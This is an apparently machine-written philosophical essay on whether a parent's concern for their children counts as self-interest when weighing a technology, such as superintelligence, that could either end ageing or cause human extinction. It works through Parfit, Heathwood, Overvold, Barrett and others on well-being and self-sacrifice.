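# Whether concern for one's own children counts as self-interest when weighing the risk of human extinction

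## What does it mean to count one's children in a selfish calculation?

In philosophy and economics, self-interest is a person's stake in how their own life goes. Whether that stake includes their children's lives is disputed, and the answer matters in practice when someone weighs a private benefit against a danger to all of humanity. Suppose a fifty-year-old parent of two, with perhaps thirty years left to live, must decide whether to support a new technology. It will either kill everyone or halt ageing, in which case the parent can expect to live for centuries. A selfish person would consider the odds and what they personally stand to gain or lose. It is much less clear what a selfish parent should consider, because the catastrophe would also kill the ten-year-old and twelve-year-old they love.

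Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) discuss a real version of this choice. Some expect AI research to produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human, and think it could either wipe out humanity or enable medicine to stop people dying of old age. There is a three-step argument about how self-interested developers should view that prospect.

### The argument in three steps

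In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect readers to wonder why AI developers don't stop out of self-interest, if superintelligence would kill them too. Yudkowsky and Soares think this selfish motive is weaker than it looks. An engineer may believe that the company will go ahead regardless, so resigning would barely change their chance of dying and would cost them a very large salary. They think wishful thinking and a professional culture used to enormous risks matter even more. Still, a developer who wants to go on living has some reason to avoid a catastrophe.

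But developers will eventually die even if they don't launch superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares a launch to a dangerous operation on a patient who will soon die without it. He calculates, on simple assumptions, that launching would raise the life expectancy of people now alive at any risk of annihilation below about 97%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a milder conclusion, that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

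Whether anyone building AI thinks this way is a separate question. *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the hurry in AI development to a "nothing to lose" attitude among people who expect ageing to kill them. A commenter objected that there is no evidence that hopes of defeating ageing drive the race, and the poster agreed that the idea was speculation. The objection does not undermine the argument from self-interest, which is about what a hypothetical selfish person could reasonably accept.

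Many developers, however, have children. A parent who would risk their own remaining thirty years for a chance to live for centuries may feel differently about risking the seventy years a ten-year-old child has left. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people who want their children to reach adulthood have asked AI engineers why they do this work, and the engineers answered that China would otherwise do it first. The same page includes an older complaint by Yudkowsky that people who would be horrified to hear from a doctor that their child had cancer will discuss human extinction with perfect calm, although extinction includes that child's death.

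Counting one's children is supposed to restore the caution lost when one considers that one will die anyway. It may restore less than expected, because the children will also grow old and die without the technology, and so stand to gain from it too. It also makes a selfish calculation more cautious only if the children belong in that calculation.

*Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), posted on LessWrong under the name disturbance, openly defends the trade. It proposes balancing caution against recklessness in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can. The aim is for AGI to arrive at the last possible moment "so that I and my close ones do not die". The writer treats this as a variant of rational egoism, the view that people should do what is best for themselves, and reports that people who heard it at meetups reacted with suspicion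 or hostility.

The formula is a little odd as a statement of egoism, because it includes "close ones" but leaves unclear whether they count because the writer would miss them, because their survival is itself good for the writer, or because the writer simply cares what happens to them. It also assumes that the same moment will suit everyone in the circle. The last possible moment is about thirty years away for a fifty-year-old and about seventy for a ten-year-old, and it may be less than a year away for a sick grandparent. If waiting makes the technology safer, the child could benefit from forty years of safety work that a parent thinking only of their own survival would want to skip.

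### Prudence, morality and partiality

*Well-being* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *Prudential concern* is concern for what is good or bad for oneself over one's whole life, as when a parent quits smoking to protect their own lungs. *Moral concern* is concern for others, or for what one owes them, that does not depend on one's own benefit, as when someone sends money to flood victims they will never meet.

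*Partiality* means giving some people more weight than strangers because of one's relation to them. A parent who pays to straighten their daughter's teeth, when the same money would buy a stranger's child a more urgent operation, is being partial. It is hard to classify partiality as either prudence or morality. It can feel like looking after one's own, but *Introduction to the Collection*, Sauchelli's guide to the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes ordinary morality as generally including special obligations towards one's family. On that description, a parent who favours their child may be doing their duty at some personal sacrifice.

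Self-interest can be defined narrowly or widely. *Narrow self-interest* covers only the length and quality of a person's own life. *Wide self-interest* also includes the welfare of the people they love, and counts it as part of their own good. Counting it this way is controversial. Nobody doubts that parents care about their children, but the further claim that a child's good fortune is therefore also the parent's needs its own argument.

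Bostrom uses nearly the same example twice, and the two uses show how easy it is to overlook the question of whether concern for descendants counts as self-interest. In a footnote, he says that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timeline than is narrowly prudent for them. A few pages later, he uses the same preference to illustrate what happens "if we expand our conception" of a person's prudential interest to include those they strongly care about. Nothing about the grandparent has changed between the two passages. Bostrom is open about the expansion, and for his purposes it hardly matters which description is right, but anyone arguing about what selfish people should accept has to choose one.

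### Doing what is best for oneself, and doing what one most wants

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the fullest account of what a self-interested person has reason to do. He calls it the Self-interest Theory, a theory of rationality that he goes on to reject. According to the theory, each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that their own life go as well as possible for them. Each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves, and it is irrational for anyone to do what they believe will be worse for themselves. When the outcome is uncertain, the rational choice is the one with the greatest expected benefit to the person choosing.

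An expected benefit is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. In Parfit's example, an act has nine chances in ten of bringing some benefit *B* and one chance in ten of bringing a loss twice as large. The sum is 0.9*B* − 0.2*B*, or 0.7*B*, so the act is worth doing. Now suppose the loss includes the deaths of the person's two children, and that counting these deaths as the parent's own loss raises the total to 12*B*. At the same odds, the sum becomes 0.9*B* − 1.2*B*, or −0.3*B*, so the act is not worth doing. The figure of 12 is arbitrary, but we cannot use the Self-interest Theory to judge the parent's gamble until we decide whether to include the children's deaths in the sum. That depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which the theory leaves open.

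Parfit points out that a purely self-interested person need not be purely selfish. If I love my family, much of my happiness comes from theirs, so what is best for me will largely overlap with what is best for them. But in some cases what is better for me is worse for the people I love, and a self-interested person does what is better for themselves in *all* of those cases. Parfit's more exact label for such people is "never self-denying".

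This definition does not mention motives. Someone may help a friend out of love, with no thought of gain, and still be never self-denying, provided that helping leaves them no worse off overall. So a parent's love for a child shows very little about whether the parent is self-interested. That depends on what the parent would do if their own good conflicted with the child's, as it may in the gamble on a longer life.

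Suppose the odds make the gamble good for the fifty-year-old parent, considered apart from the children, but bad for the children, and the parent refuses. If the children's lives are not part of the parent's good, the Self-interest Theory implies that this refusal is irrational. Most people would find that hard to believe, and a rival theory, which Parfit calls the Present-aim Theory, explains why. In its simplest version, each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires, whether or not those desires concern ourselves. A second version substitutes the desires we would have if we knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit's preferred version adds that some desires are open to rational criticism and that reason may require others. On any of these versions, a well-informed parent who wants above all that their children should live acts rationally in turning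 the gamble down, so long as that desire survives criticism.

Special concern for one's own children very probably passes Parfit's test, which treats concern as irrational when it depends on an arbitrary line. He imagines a man who cares greatly about anyone living within a mile of his home and hardly at all about people a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit does not think it irrational to care more about members of one's own community. He does not apply the test to children at this point, but being someone's parent looks like a far better reason for special concern than living in the same town.

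However, the simplest version of the Present-aim Theory comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that it is not irrational even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. If the parent's refusal is rational merely because it serves what the parent wants, then a childless developer who wants a long life and cares about nobody is equally rational in accepting appalling odds for everyone else. Parfit thinks a preference like the one in Hume's example may be irrational in itself, which is one reason he moves to the more critical version.

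Parfit's case for rational self-sacrifice rests on an example he calls My Heroic Death. He imagines choosing a painful death that will save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and most wants to save them. He also knows that the choice is worse for him, because if he let the others die, remorse would not trouble him and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The detail about remorse blocks the reply that he is acting for his own peace of mind. Parfit concludes that the sacrifice is rational even though it is bad for the person who makes it. He admits that the argument is not decisive, since a defender of the Self-interest Theory can insist that concern for oneself is the one supremely rational desire. That seems a very strong claim. A parent could likewise refuse the gamble, giving up a good chance of living for centuries so that the children keep their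 seventy years, and it would be strange to call this irrational.

Parfit rejects the popular argument that the parent sacrificed nothing, and that the refusal was self-interested, because the parent did what they most wanted. He replies that this makes the claim true by definition and therefore empty. If "best for me" just means "what I most want, knowing the facts", then nobody who is clear-headed can ever sacrifice anything, and even the hero above did what was best for himself. This definition would also ruin the argument about extinction. The original claim, that a self-interested person could accept a high risk, was meant to apply to people who put their own lives first. Under the new definition, it applies to people with any set of priorities, so nobody can use it to decide what risk to accept.

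Parfit argues that it may be worse for people to be never self-denying, because some of the best things in life come only to those who care more about something other than their own interests. He also lists having children among the ways in which we predictably change our own motives. A self-interested person might therefore have excellent reason to become a devoted parent, knowing that devotion will make their life richer and will one day lead them to act against their own interests. Under the Self-interest Theory, it is rational to acquire the devotion but irrational to make the sacrifices it leads to. Parfit does not think this refutes the theory, but it does mean that "children are good for me" and "this sacrifice for my child is good for me" are separate claims, and the first gives very little support to the second.

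### Three accounts of why the child matters

A child's fate could bear on a parent's decision in at least three ways. It might affect the parent's own good only through the parent's feelings, such as the pleasure of watching the child grow up, the fear of losing them, and the grief if they die. It might be part of the parent's good directly, so that the parent's life goes worse if the child dies young, whatever the parent feels or knows. Or it might not affect the parent's good at all, but still give the parent strong reasons to act, out of duty or love. A parent could sensibly combine these accounts, but they give different results in a catastrophe that kills everyone in the same minute.

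If only feelings count toward self-interest, the children's deaths add almost nothing to what the parent loses in that minute, because nobody survives to grieve. Dread beforehand might count against the gamble, but a parent who stayed cheerful to the end would lose exactly as much as a childless person of the same age and prospects. If the child's life is part of the parent's own good, the parent loses more than the childless person, even without learning of the child's death. If the parent's reasons for protecting the child are not self-interested, the parent's own loss is again no larger than the childless person's, but the parent may still have overwhelming reason to refuse the gamble.

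Whether concern for one's children counts as self-interest may make no difference to a parent who already loves their children and acts on it, since they will refuse the gamble either way. It matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to persuade a developer by appealing to self-interest. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that most people don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. That appeal requires no concern for strangers or distant generations, but it groups a person's own death with the deaths of their family, and only the first is uncontroversially a matter of self-interest.

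A parent who is indifferent to strangers and aims only at their own good might leave their children out when weighing the risk of extinction. If a child's survival is part of the parent's own good, this is a miscalculation, and a critic can show that by appealing to self-interest alone. If the child matters only through the parent's feelings, that appeal is weak when extinction would be quick, because the parent would have little time to grieve. If the reasons to care about the child aren't self-interested, the parent has made no mistake about their own interests, and the critic has to appeal to love, which the parent may well have, or to duty, which they may reject. Wide self-interest adds only the welfare of people the person loves, so it doesn't give a parent who doesn't love their children a reason to count them.

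Even a successful appeal to parents' concern for their children would have a limited effect. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues that someone acting for private gain will accept more danger than is good for society, because most of the harm of extinction falls on other people. A parent who counts two children as part of their own good includes two more deaths in the selfish calculation but still leaves out about eight billion.

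## Can what happens to a child be good or bad for the parent?

Parents usually learn how their children are doing, and the news makes them happy or miserable. To find out whether a child's fate affects a parent's own good in any other way, philosophers imagine cases in which the parent never learns what happened. Suppose a mother moves abroad when her son is twenty and loses touch with him. He falls ill and spends the next thirty years in pain and poverty. She pictures him thriving, and dies at eighty without learning otherwise. His life has gone badly, but it is much harder to say whether hers went worse because of it. A catastrophe that killed everyone at once would leave parents just as ignorant, so a critic who thinks selfish parents should count their children's deaths needs an answer to this question.

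The answer depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), divides theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. This classification has become standard, according to Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”*.

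### If only experience counts

A hedonist has to say that the mother's life went no worse, because a hedonist counts only how life feels from the inside. Her fond thoughts about her son were as pleasant as they would have been if he had really been thriving.

Parfit prefers a more flexible hedonism, but it leads to the same answer here. He points out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no single sensation in common. He thinks they are alike in that we want them while we are having them. On the resulting theory, Preference-Hedonism, one experience is better for someone than another if they prefer it. He borrows the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being happily confused. A Preference-Hedonist could likewise say that a father is better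 off sitting in anguish beside his dying daughter than lying sedated at home, if he prefers that. But knowing that one's child is happy can feel exactly like falsely believing it, so even a Preference-Hedonist has no reason to think the mother was unlucky.

Parents' choices about their children do not refute hedonism. Suppose a parent can either have a sick child cured and believe ever afterwards that the child died, or let the child die and believe that the child was cured. Nearly every parent would choose the cure, and a hedonist has to say that this choice makes the parent's own life worse. A hedonist can accept that, because the parent may be giving up peace of mind for the child's sake, much as Parfit's hero gives up his life. The choice shows that parents want more than pleasant experiences, but not that getting what they want is good for them.

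Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, describes a similar disagreement about a writer who happily believes that his novel has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Readers who pity the novelist will probably pity the mother more, though someone who pities neither can remain a hedonist.

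### If getting what one wants counts

A desire theorist can say that the mother's life did go worse, because she wanted her son to thrive and he didn't. It doesn't matter that she never felt disappointed, since whether a desire is fulfilled depends only on whether what the person wants happens. On the simplest version, which Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, fulfilling any desire is good for the person who has it. This is the easiest way to count a child's life as part of a parent's good. It would also make the child a large part of that good, since people want few things as strongly, or for as long, as they want their children to be all right.

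Parfit rejects the Unrestricted Theory with a brief example. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowing. The Unrestricted Theory implies that this recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers usually call the example the stranger on the train, after an earlier version set on a train.

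Parfit's example would still be convincing if he had learned what happened to the stranger. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, supposes that someone keeps the wish for years and then learns that it came true. It still seems that only the stranger is better off.

This makes it harder to explain how a child's life can be good or bad for the parent, because the case of the stranger is much like that of the emigrant's son. In both, someone strongly wants another person's life to go well and never learns whether it does. A desire theorist who thinks that the son's life affects his parent's well-being, but that the stranger's life doesn't affect the well-being of the person who wished them well, has to find a relevant difference between the cases. Heathwood calls the general difficulty the problem of remote desires and says that it still has no generally accepted solution.

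Parfit proposes counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. A man who wants other people not to deceive him has a desire about his own life, so it is bad for him if they do, even if he never finds out. His wish for the stranger's recovery is about somebody else's life, so the theory doesn't count it.

Parfit then considers an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. Speaking as the exile, Parfit says that if an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, "this is not bad for me, and does not make my life go worse". He anticipates the reply that a parent wants to live the life *of someone whose children's lives go well*, which sounds like a desire about the parent's own life. Parfit says it isn't really one, and compares it to the sense in which he changes Confucius by cutting his own cheek while shaving. The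 cut makes it true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where, much later, somebody cut one more cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius himself.

The answer changes if the exile partly caused his children's misfortunes. Suppose he tried to give them the right education, good habits and psychological strength, and that one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent. Unknown to him, the education leaves one child unemployable, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief, partly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up. On the Success Theory, this is bad for him because he has failed at something he was trying to do with his own life. The emigrant mother's life therefore went worse, on this theory, only if she helped cause her son's troubles. An avalanche is a greater misfortune for a child than unemployment, but only the unemployment makes the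 parent's life go worse, because the theory counts only failures that are part of the parent's own life.

### A catastrophe the parent helped to cause

On the Success Theory, extinction can be worse for parents who helped to cause it. Suppose an engineer helps to build a superintelligence that kills the engineer's family and a florist's family. Both the engineer and the florist wanted above all to be good parents. The florist's case is much like the avalanche, because the deaths are a terrible loss to the children but need not make the florist's own life worse. The engineer, however, helped to kill their own children, which counts as failing as a parent if anything does.

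Parfit's wording is a little narrower, because he speaks of mistakes the exile made *as a parent*, and the engineer made theirs at work. But protecting a child is surely part of being a parent, wherever the threat comes from. A chemist who brings something poisonous home from the laboratory can't defend his record as a father by saying he was only doing his job. An engineer who thinks being a good parent means paying for a good school might still be an exception, since the Success Theory is based on the parent's own desires.

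A parent can also help to cause a child's death without failing as a parent. If a mother agrees to a risky operation because her daughter will otherwise die within weeks, and the daughter dies in surgery, nobody would say that the mother let her down. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to operating on a dying patient, and if the comparison is apt, the engineer has the same excuse. The comparison is less apt for a healthy ten-year-old with seventy years left, who could wait for a safer operation. So whether the engineer has failed as a parent depends on whether the risk was reasonable for the children, even if the engineer stood to gain from it.

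The excuse that someone else would build the system anyway is much weaker here. On Parfit's account, the children's misfortunes count against a parent if they are *in part* the result of the parent's mistakes, which can be true even if a rival company was two months behind. An engineer who resigned would avoid this failure even if the children still died on the same day. A selfish parent who accepts the Success Theory therefore has a reason to avoid contributing to their children's deaths, which is not quite the same as a reason to keep them alive. This reason would matter most to the people building the system, and hardly at all to someone in another line of work deciding how to vote.

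Heathwood thinks the Success Theory leaves out too much. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want many things in their own lives, and the team is just as much a part of who they are. A win seems good for such a person, but a Success Theorist has to deny that it is. The objection seems even stronger if we replace the win with a daughter's recovery. But the example may appeal to us partly because we picture the fan watching the match. If the fan is on a boat with no radio and never hears the score, the win seems much less like a benefit, and the exile is in roughly the same position.

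### If raising a child is good in itself

Objective list theorists think some things are good or bad for a parent whether or not the parent wants them. Parfit's sample list of good things includes moral goodness, knowledge, the development of one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent. In his example, Success Theorists think being deceived is bad for us because we don't want it, whereas objective list theorists think its badness explains why we don't want it.

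The difference matters for a father who never cared about his children and never wanted to be good at raising them. On the Success Theory, he hasn't failed at anything he was trying to do. On Parfit's sample list, he has missed one of the best things in life without realising it. A critic could use the list to appeal to the self-interest of a parent who doesn't love their children, though such a parent is not very likely to accept it.

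Brighouse and Swift (2014), in *The Goods of Parenting*, explain in more detail what parents gain. They think a person can go a whole lifetime wrongly believing that something was good for them, so they don't treat a parent's own opinion as final. Their account centres on the parent's role as a *fiduciary*, someone responsible for looking after another person's interests. Lawyers and doctors are fiduciaries too, but a parent's position is unusual because a young child depends wholly on the parent and cannot leave. The parent also often has to overrule the child in ways that would be overbearing towards a spouse, such as locking away the bleach, refusing a third helping of ice cream, or serving whole-grain pasta the child dislikes.

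The parent also helps form the values by which the child will later judge what is worth having. A client usually comes to a lawyer with views about what they want, but a small child has none. The parent has to prepare the child to think independently, even if the child ends up rejecting the parent. A young child also loves and confides without reserve, while a good parent sometimes has to hide disappointment, anger or amusement.

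Brighouse and Swift think that raising a child is good for the adult. In their view, parents take pleasure in loving a child, seeing the world from the child's point of view and consoling the child when things go wrong. Parents also learn about themselves, and learn not to use some of the control they have. Brighouse and Swift conclude that for many adults, no friend, lover or pet can take the place of a child.

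Brighouse and Swift test this by imagining children who need no more care than guinea pigs to grow into well-adjusted adults. Being responsible for such a child would still have some value, but most of what makes parenting good for the parent would be missing, because it comes from meeting needs as demanding as those of real children. They don't claim that everyone needs to be a parent. Some people flourish fully without children, some would be worse off as parents, and poverty can make parenting a source of anxiety.

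This is good evidence that *having and raising* a child can be part of a parent's own good, but weaker evidence that the child's welfare can be. The emigrant mother had twenty years of the relationship with her son, and his later illness does not take them away. A parent whose child dies at ten loses years of raising the child that a parent whose child dies at forty has mostly had, though few bereaved parents would call the later death a smaller loss. Ferracioli (2015), in *Why the Family?*, objects that Brighouse and Swift's account of the interests at stake does not fit the different stages of parenthood or different cultures. If adult children matter as much to a parent's good as young ones do, something other than raising them must explain why.

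An objective list theorist could add to the list that one's children's lives go well. The emigrant mother would then have lost something herself. This doesn't seem far-fetched, but the theorist needs a reason to include the welfare of one's own children and leave out the stranger's. The obvious reason is the relationship, but the theorist would then have to explain why the son's fortunes still affect his mother's welfare when their relationship ended decades ago.

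Parfit also discusses a view that combines subjective and objective elements, and Heathwood suspects Parfit liked it best. On one version, a valuable relationship is good for a parent only if the parent wants or enjoys it. The indifferent father would then gain little from being a better parent unless he came to care about it.

### Can a parent still make a sacrifice?

Counting every wish for the child as part of the parent's good leaves no room for sacrifice. Parfit saw the same problem in equating "best for me" with "what I most want". Suppose a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a lorry, and she wanted him to live more than she wanted to live herself. If his survival is good for her in proportion to how much she wanted it, she seems to have gained more than she lost.

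Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, pressed this objection in detail against theories that equate a person's self-interest with what they most want to do, all things considered, when they have complete information. The argument runs as follows:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, foresees the loss, and could have done something else that would have been better for them.
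2. When people act voluntarily, they do what they most want to do.
3. If they also know what each option involves, their choice reflects an informed preference.
4. On the theories in question, whatever a person prefers with full information is best for them.
5. So nothing else they could have done would have been better for them, and the act was not a self-sacrifice.

Overvold uses "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including the wish to do one's duty, and he says his opponents do the same. This is his answer to the objection that people sometimes act from duty, against what they want.

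In one example, a father of four wants more than anything to send his sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a very large life insurance policy. He takes his own life in a way that looks like an accident, and the sons complete their education and live happily. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, adds what would have happened if the father had lived. The sons would have led decent though less rewarding lives, and the father would have had spells of guilt, got over them, and enjoyed many good years. He knew all this when he chose. He obviously gave up a good life for his sons, so a theory on which he did what was best for himself must be wrong.

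Overvold considers returning to hedonism, on which the father clearly loses by dying, but he thinks that people also benefit from things other than pleasure, such as knowledge and achievement. He prefers to limit which desires count towards a person's self-interest. He proposes that a desire for something to be true at a certain time counts only if its being true requires the person to exist at that time. The father's wish to eat a good dinner tonight counts, because he has to exist to eat it. His wish that his sons be at college in four years does not, because they can be there whether or not he exists. Once that wish is set aside, living is better for him, so his death is a real sacrifice.

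This solves the problem by excluding the child's life from the parent's good. On this view, the emigrant mother has lost nothing, because her son could have thrived without her. A child's death could still harm a parent by making the parent miserable, because the wish not to be miserable passes the test.

The restriction doesn't work very well even for its original purpose. Barrett repeats the philosopher David Velleman's objection that people must exist to do their duty, so the wish to do one's duty passes the test. Doing one's duty can then count as being in one's own interest even when it requires a terrible sacrifice. Similarly, if what the mother in the lorry case most wants is that *she* should save her son, her wish requires her existence, and we must again say that she sacrificed nothing.

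Heathwood raises a different objection, that people's wishes for their children's success clearly do bear on how well their own lives go. Richard Brandt, whose earlier theory was Overvold's main target, came to accept Overvold's argument but not the restriction Overvold proposed as a remedy. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt calls the restriction counterintuitive and rejects the desire theory as a whole.

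### Counting the child without making the child everything

Heathwood has a more promising reply, which counts the parent's wishes for the child toward the parent's welfare but still allows the parent's act to be a sacrifice. Overvold's opponents ask which whole life the father prefers when he chooses. Heathwood thinks they should instead take each life the father might lead and weigh the desires he would have in it that come true against those that don't. On this view, the father's present preference between the two lives gets no special weight.

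Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sons' education adds 40 units to the father's own good in the short life. In the long life, his disappointment about the sons subtracts 40, but decades of friendship, work and ordinary pleasures add 200. The long life totals 160 and the short life 40, so by dying he gives up 120 units of his own good. He makes a large sacrifice even when the effect of his sons' education on him is counted in both lives.

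Heathwood anticipates the objection that a well-informed person would always prefer the life with the higher score. He replies that people avoid the dentist even when they know they will regret it. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two options. She can live in decadence and want nothing else while everyone around her is miserable, or she can toil and hate it while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the second life, even though she can see that the first would satisfy far more of her desires.

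Heathwood has more trouble explaining a sacrifice when no long future is at stake. In another of his examples, Alice spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen when she could have gone dancing. If she wants to be at the soup kitchen all evening, she seems to be getting what she wants. Heathwood says that we should compare her evening with the one she would have had at the disco, using the desires she would have had there. She gave something up if she would have soon forgotten the soup kitchen and had a wonderful time, but that is not obvious if she would have spent the whole night wishing she were at the soup kitchen. The same seems true of parents. A father who misses a party to sit with his feverish daughter hasn't lost much if he would have spent the party wishing he were at home.

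If Heathwood is right, a parent's choices don't show how much the child contributes to the parent's own good. Overvold's father gives up the rest of his life for four college educations, which add much less to his own good than the rest of his life would have. So a parent's willingness to die for a child doesn't show that the child's life makes up more than half of the parent's own good. For someone who might live for centuries, the difference between the child's weight in the parent's choices and in the parent's own good could be enormous, since the extra years would bring many fulfilled desires and the grief for a child might fade after a few decades.

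Parfit thinks it is a mistake to add up desires in this way. He imagines someone who makes you addicted to a harmless drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning, you wake with an intense desire for an injection and immediately fulfil it. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful. Simple addition implies that the addiction has greatly improved your life. It also implies that an endless life in which each day is barely worth living would be better than fifty superb years. Parfit would count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Many parents would prefer thirty more years with their children to several centuries without them, and on a global theory that preference could determine which life is better for them.

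Heathwood describes a case that is uncomfortable for his own approach. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. You would never see your present family again, but a pill would gradually make you want your new life and stop missing the old one. Counting the desires within each life can favour taking the pill. If we reject that result by going back to preferences about whole lives, Overvold's problem returns, because the father in his example preferred the short life. Parfit avoids this problem by counting only preferences about one's own life, but he then cannot count the avalanche as bad for the parent.

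### For whose sake does the parent want it?

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler gave a simpler reason why caring about a child isn't selfish. Adams (1997) calls his work the natural starting point for English-language discussion of whether self-love and altruism can harmonise. Butler argued that a hungry person wants food, not merely the happiness it brings, and that eating would give us little pleasure if we weren't hungry first. So having a desire, and being pleased when it is fulfilled, does not show that I want the thing for my own benefit. A mother feels relief when her son is safe because she already cares about him, so it would be backwards to say that she cares about him to get the relief.

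Butler's point about motives refutes the claim that every parent secretly acts out of self-interest, but it leaves open whether a son's safety *benefits* his mother. Butler seems to have thought that a person's interest consists in enjoying the things their particular desires aim at, which might well include the son's safety.

Barrett bases a theory of well-being on the fact that we can want the same thing for different people's sakes. A woman who is up for a prestigious award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. A parent might say to a reckless child, "I want you to be okay selfishly; please wear a helmet for me." Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that they want it for their *own* sake. On this view, the recovery of the stranger on the train isn't good for us, because we want it for the stranger's sake. The mother who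 dies under the lorry still makes a sacrifice, because she wanted her son to live mainly for his sake. But a child's life going well can still be partly good for the parent, because people in close relationships usually want things to go well for each other partly for their own sake as well as the other person's.

Barrett takes no side on whether people have to know that a desire has come true to benefit from it. If they don't, the son's misery made the emigrant mother's life worse to the extent that she wanted him to thrive for her own sake.

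Although Barrett doesn't discuss it, his theory implies that the vain father who wants his daughter's award for himself has more at stake in her success than a father who wants it purely for her. Likewise, the most selfless parents would have the weakest self-interested reason to protect their children from extinction. They would protect them anyway, so wide self-interest is a poor measure of parental love.

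Darwall also asks for whose sake we want things, but from the standpoint of someone who cares about the parent. On his view, a person's welfare is what one should want for that person insofar as one cares about them, which can differ from what the person values. He mentions things he tries to provide for his own children that will produce results, if at all, only decades after he is dead, when those results can hardly benefit him. A friend who cared about the mother in the road might wish, for her sake, that she had jumped clear, and that is enough to make her death a sacrifice.

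Darwall's approach gives an attractive answer about the emigrant. If an old friend of hers found out what had happened to her son, it would be natural for the friend to think "I wish, for her sake, that he had been all right". Hardly anyone would think this about a stranger she once met on a train. But Darwall offers an account of what the word "welfare" means, which he distinguishes from a theory of which things are good for us. Another friend might feel sorry only for the son, and we couldn't tell from the definition which friend was right.

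According to Barrett, the philosopher Connie Rosati objects that an account like Darwall's may be circular. If wanting something for a person's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them, we can't use it to explain what "good for them" means. Darwall had anticipated this worry, and argued that caring about someone is a psychological state we can recognise without defining it in terms of welfare. Barrett adds that we can want something for a person's sake without thinking it is good for them. A parent can want a debauched but contented son to become virtuous, for the son's sake, while admitting that it will make him worse off. This example supports Barrett's own theory but seems to count against Darwall's, because if the parent is right to want this, what we should want for someone's sake isn't always what is good for them.

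One could also deny that a sacrifice must leave a person worse off overall. In ordinary speech, a mother who gives up a career she loved to nurse her son has sacrificed that career, even if she is happier as a result. On this looser definition, Overvold's conclusion doesn't follow, whatever theory of well-being is right. But someone who dies to save a child usually seems to have lost on balance, and we would still want a theory of well-being that allows for this.

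Several theories can allow for that loss and still count the son's welfare as part of the emigrant's own good. A desire theorist can add up desires as Heathwood does, but must then accept that the stranger's recovery was slightly good for Parfit. Barrett can count the son's welfare if the emigrant wanted him to thrive partly for her own sake. An objective list theorist can list the welfare of one's children alongside the relationship. On the Success Theory, the son's misery counts only if the emigrant helped to cause it. Hedonism and Overvold's restriction leave it out entirely.

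The theory that fails is that whatever an informed parent most prefers is best for the parent. Without that theory, a parent's willingness to die for a child is not enough to prove that the child's life is worth more to the parent, in purely selfish terms, than the parent's own.

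## What does a parent lose in human extinction that an ordinary death would leave intact?

A parent who dies of a heart attack loses the rest of their own life, but their children may still grow up and grow old. In human extinction, the children die too. We can most easily see whether that makes extinction a greater loss *for the parent* by comparing deaths in which the parent loses the same number of years and only the children's fates differ.

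Take a fifty-year-old mother who would otherwise live to eighty, with a son of ten and a daughter of twelve. In an *ordinary death*, she dies today and her children live into old age. In a *sudden catastrophe*, all three die today at the same moment. In a *later disaster*, she dies today and something kills the children twenty years from now. She loses thirty years in each of these three cases. In *bereavement*, the children die today and she lives to eighty without them, so she loses no years.

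The comparison assumes that it is bad for her to miss those thirty years. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus would have disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument that being dead can't be bad for anyone, because only pleasant experiences are good for us in themselves, only painful ones are bad, and a dead person has no experiences. The usual reply is that something can be bad for us because of what it prevents. An anaesthetic that makes someone sleep through a joyful occasion is bad for them even though it doesn't hurt. A hedonist can say the same about death, by comparing the total happiness in the mother's life if she dies at fifty with the total if she lives to eighty. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, argues that Epicurus's own hedonism implies that death normally does harm us, although there is no time at which it does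 so.

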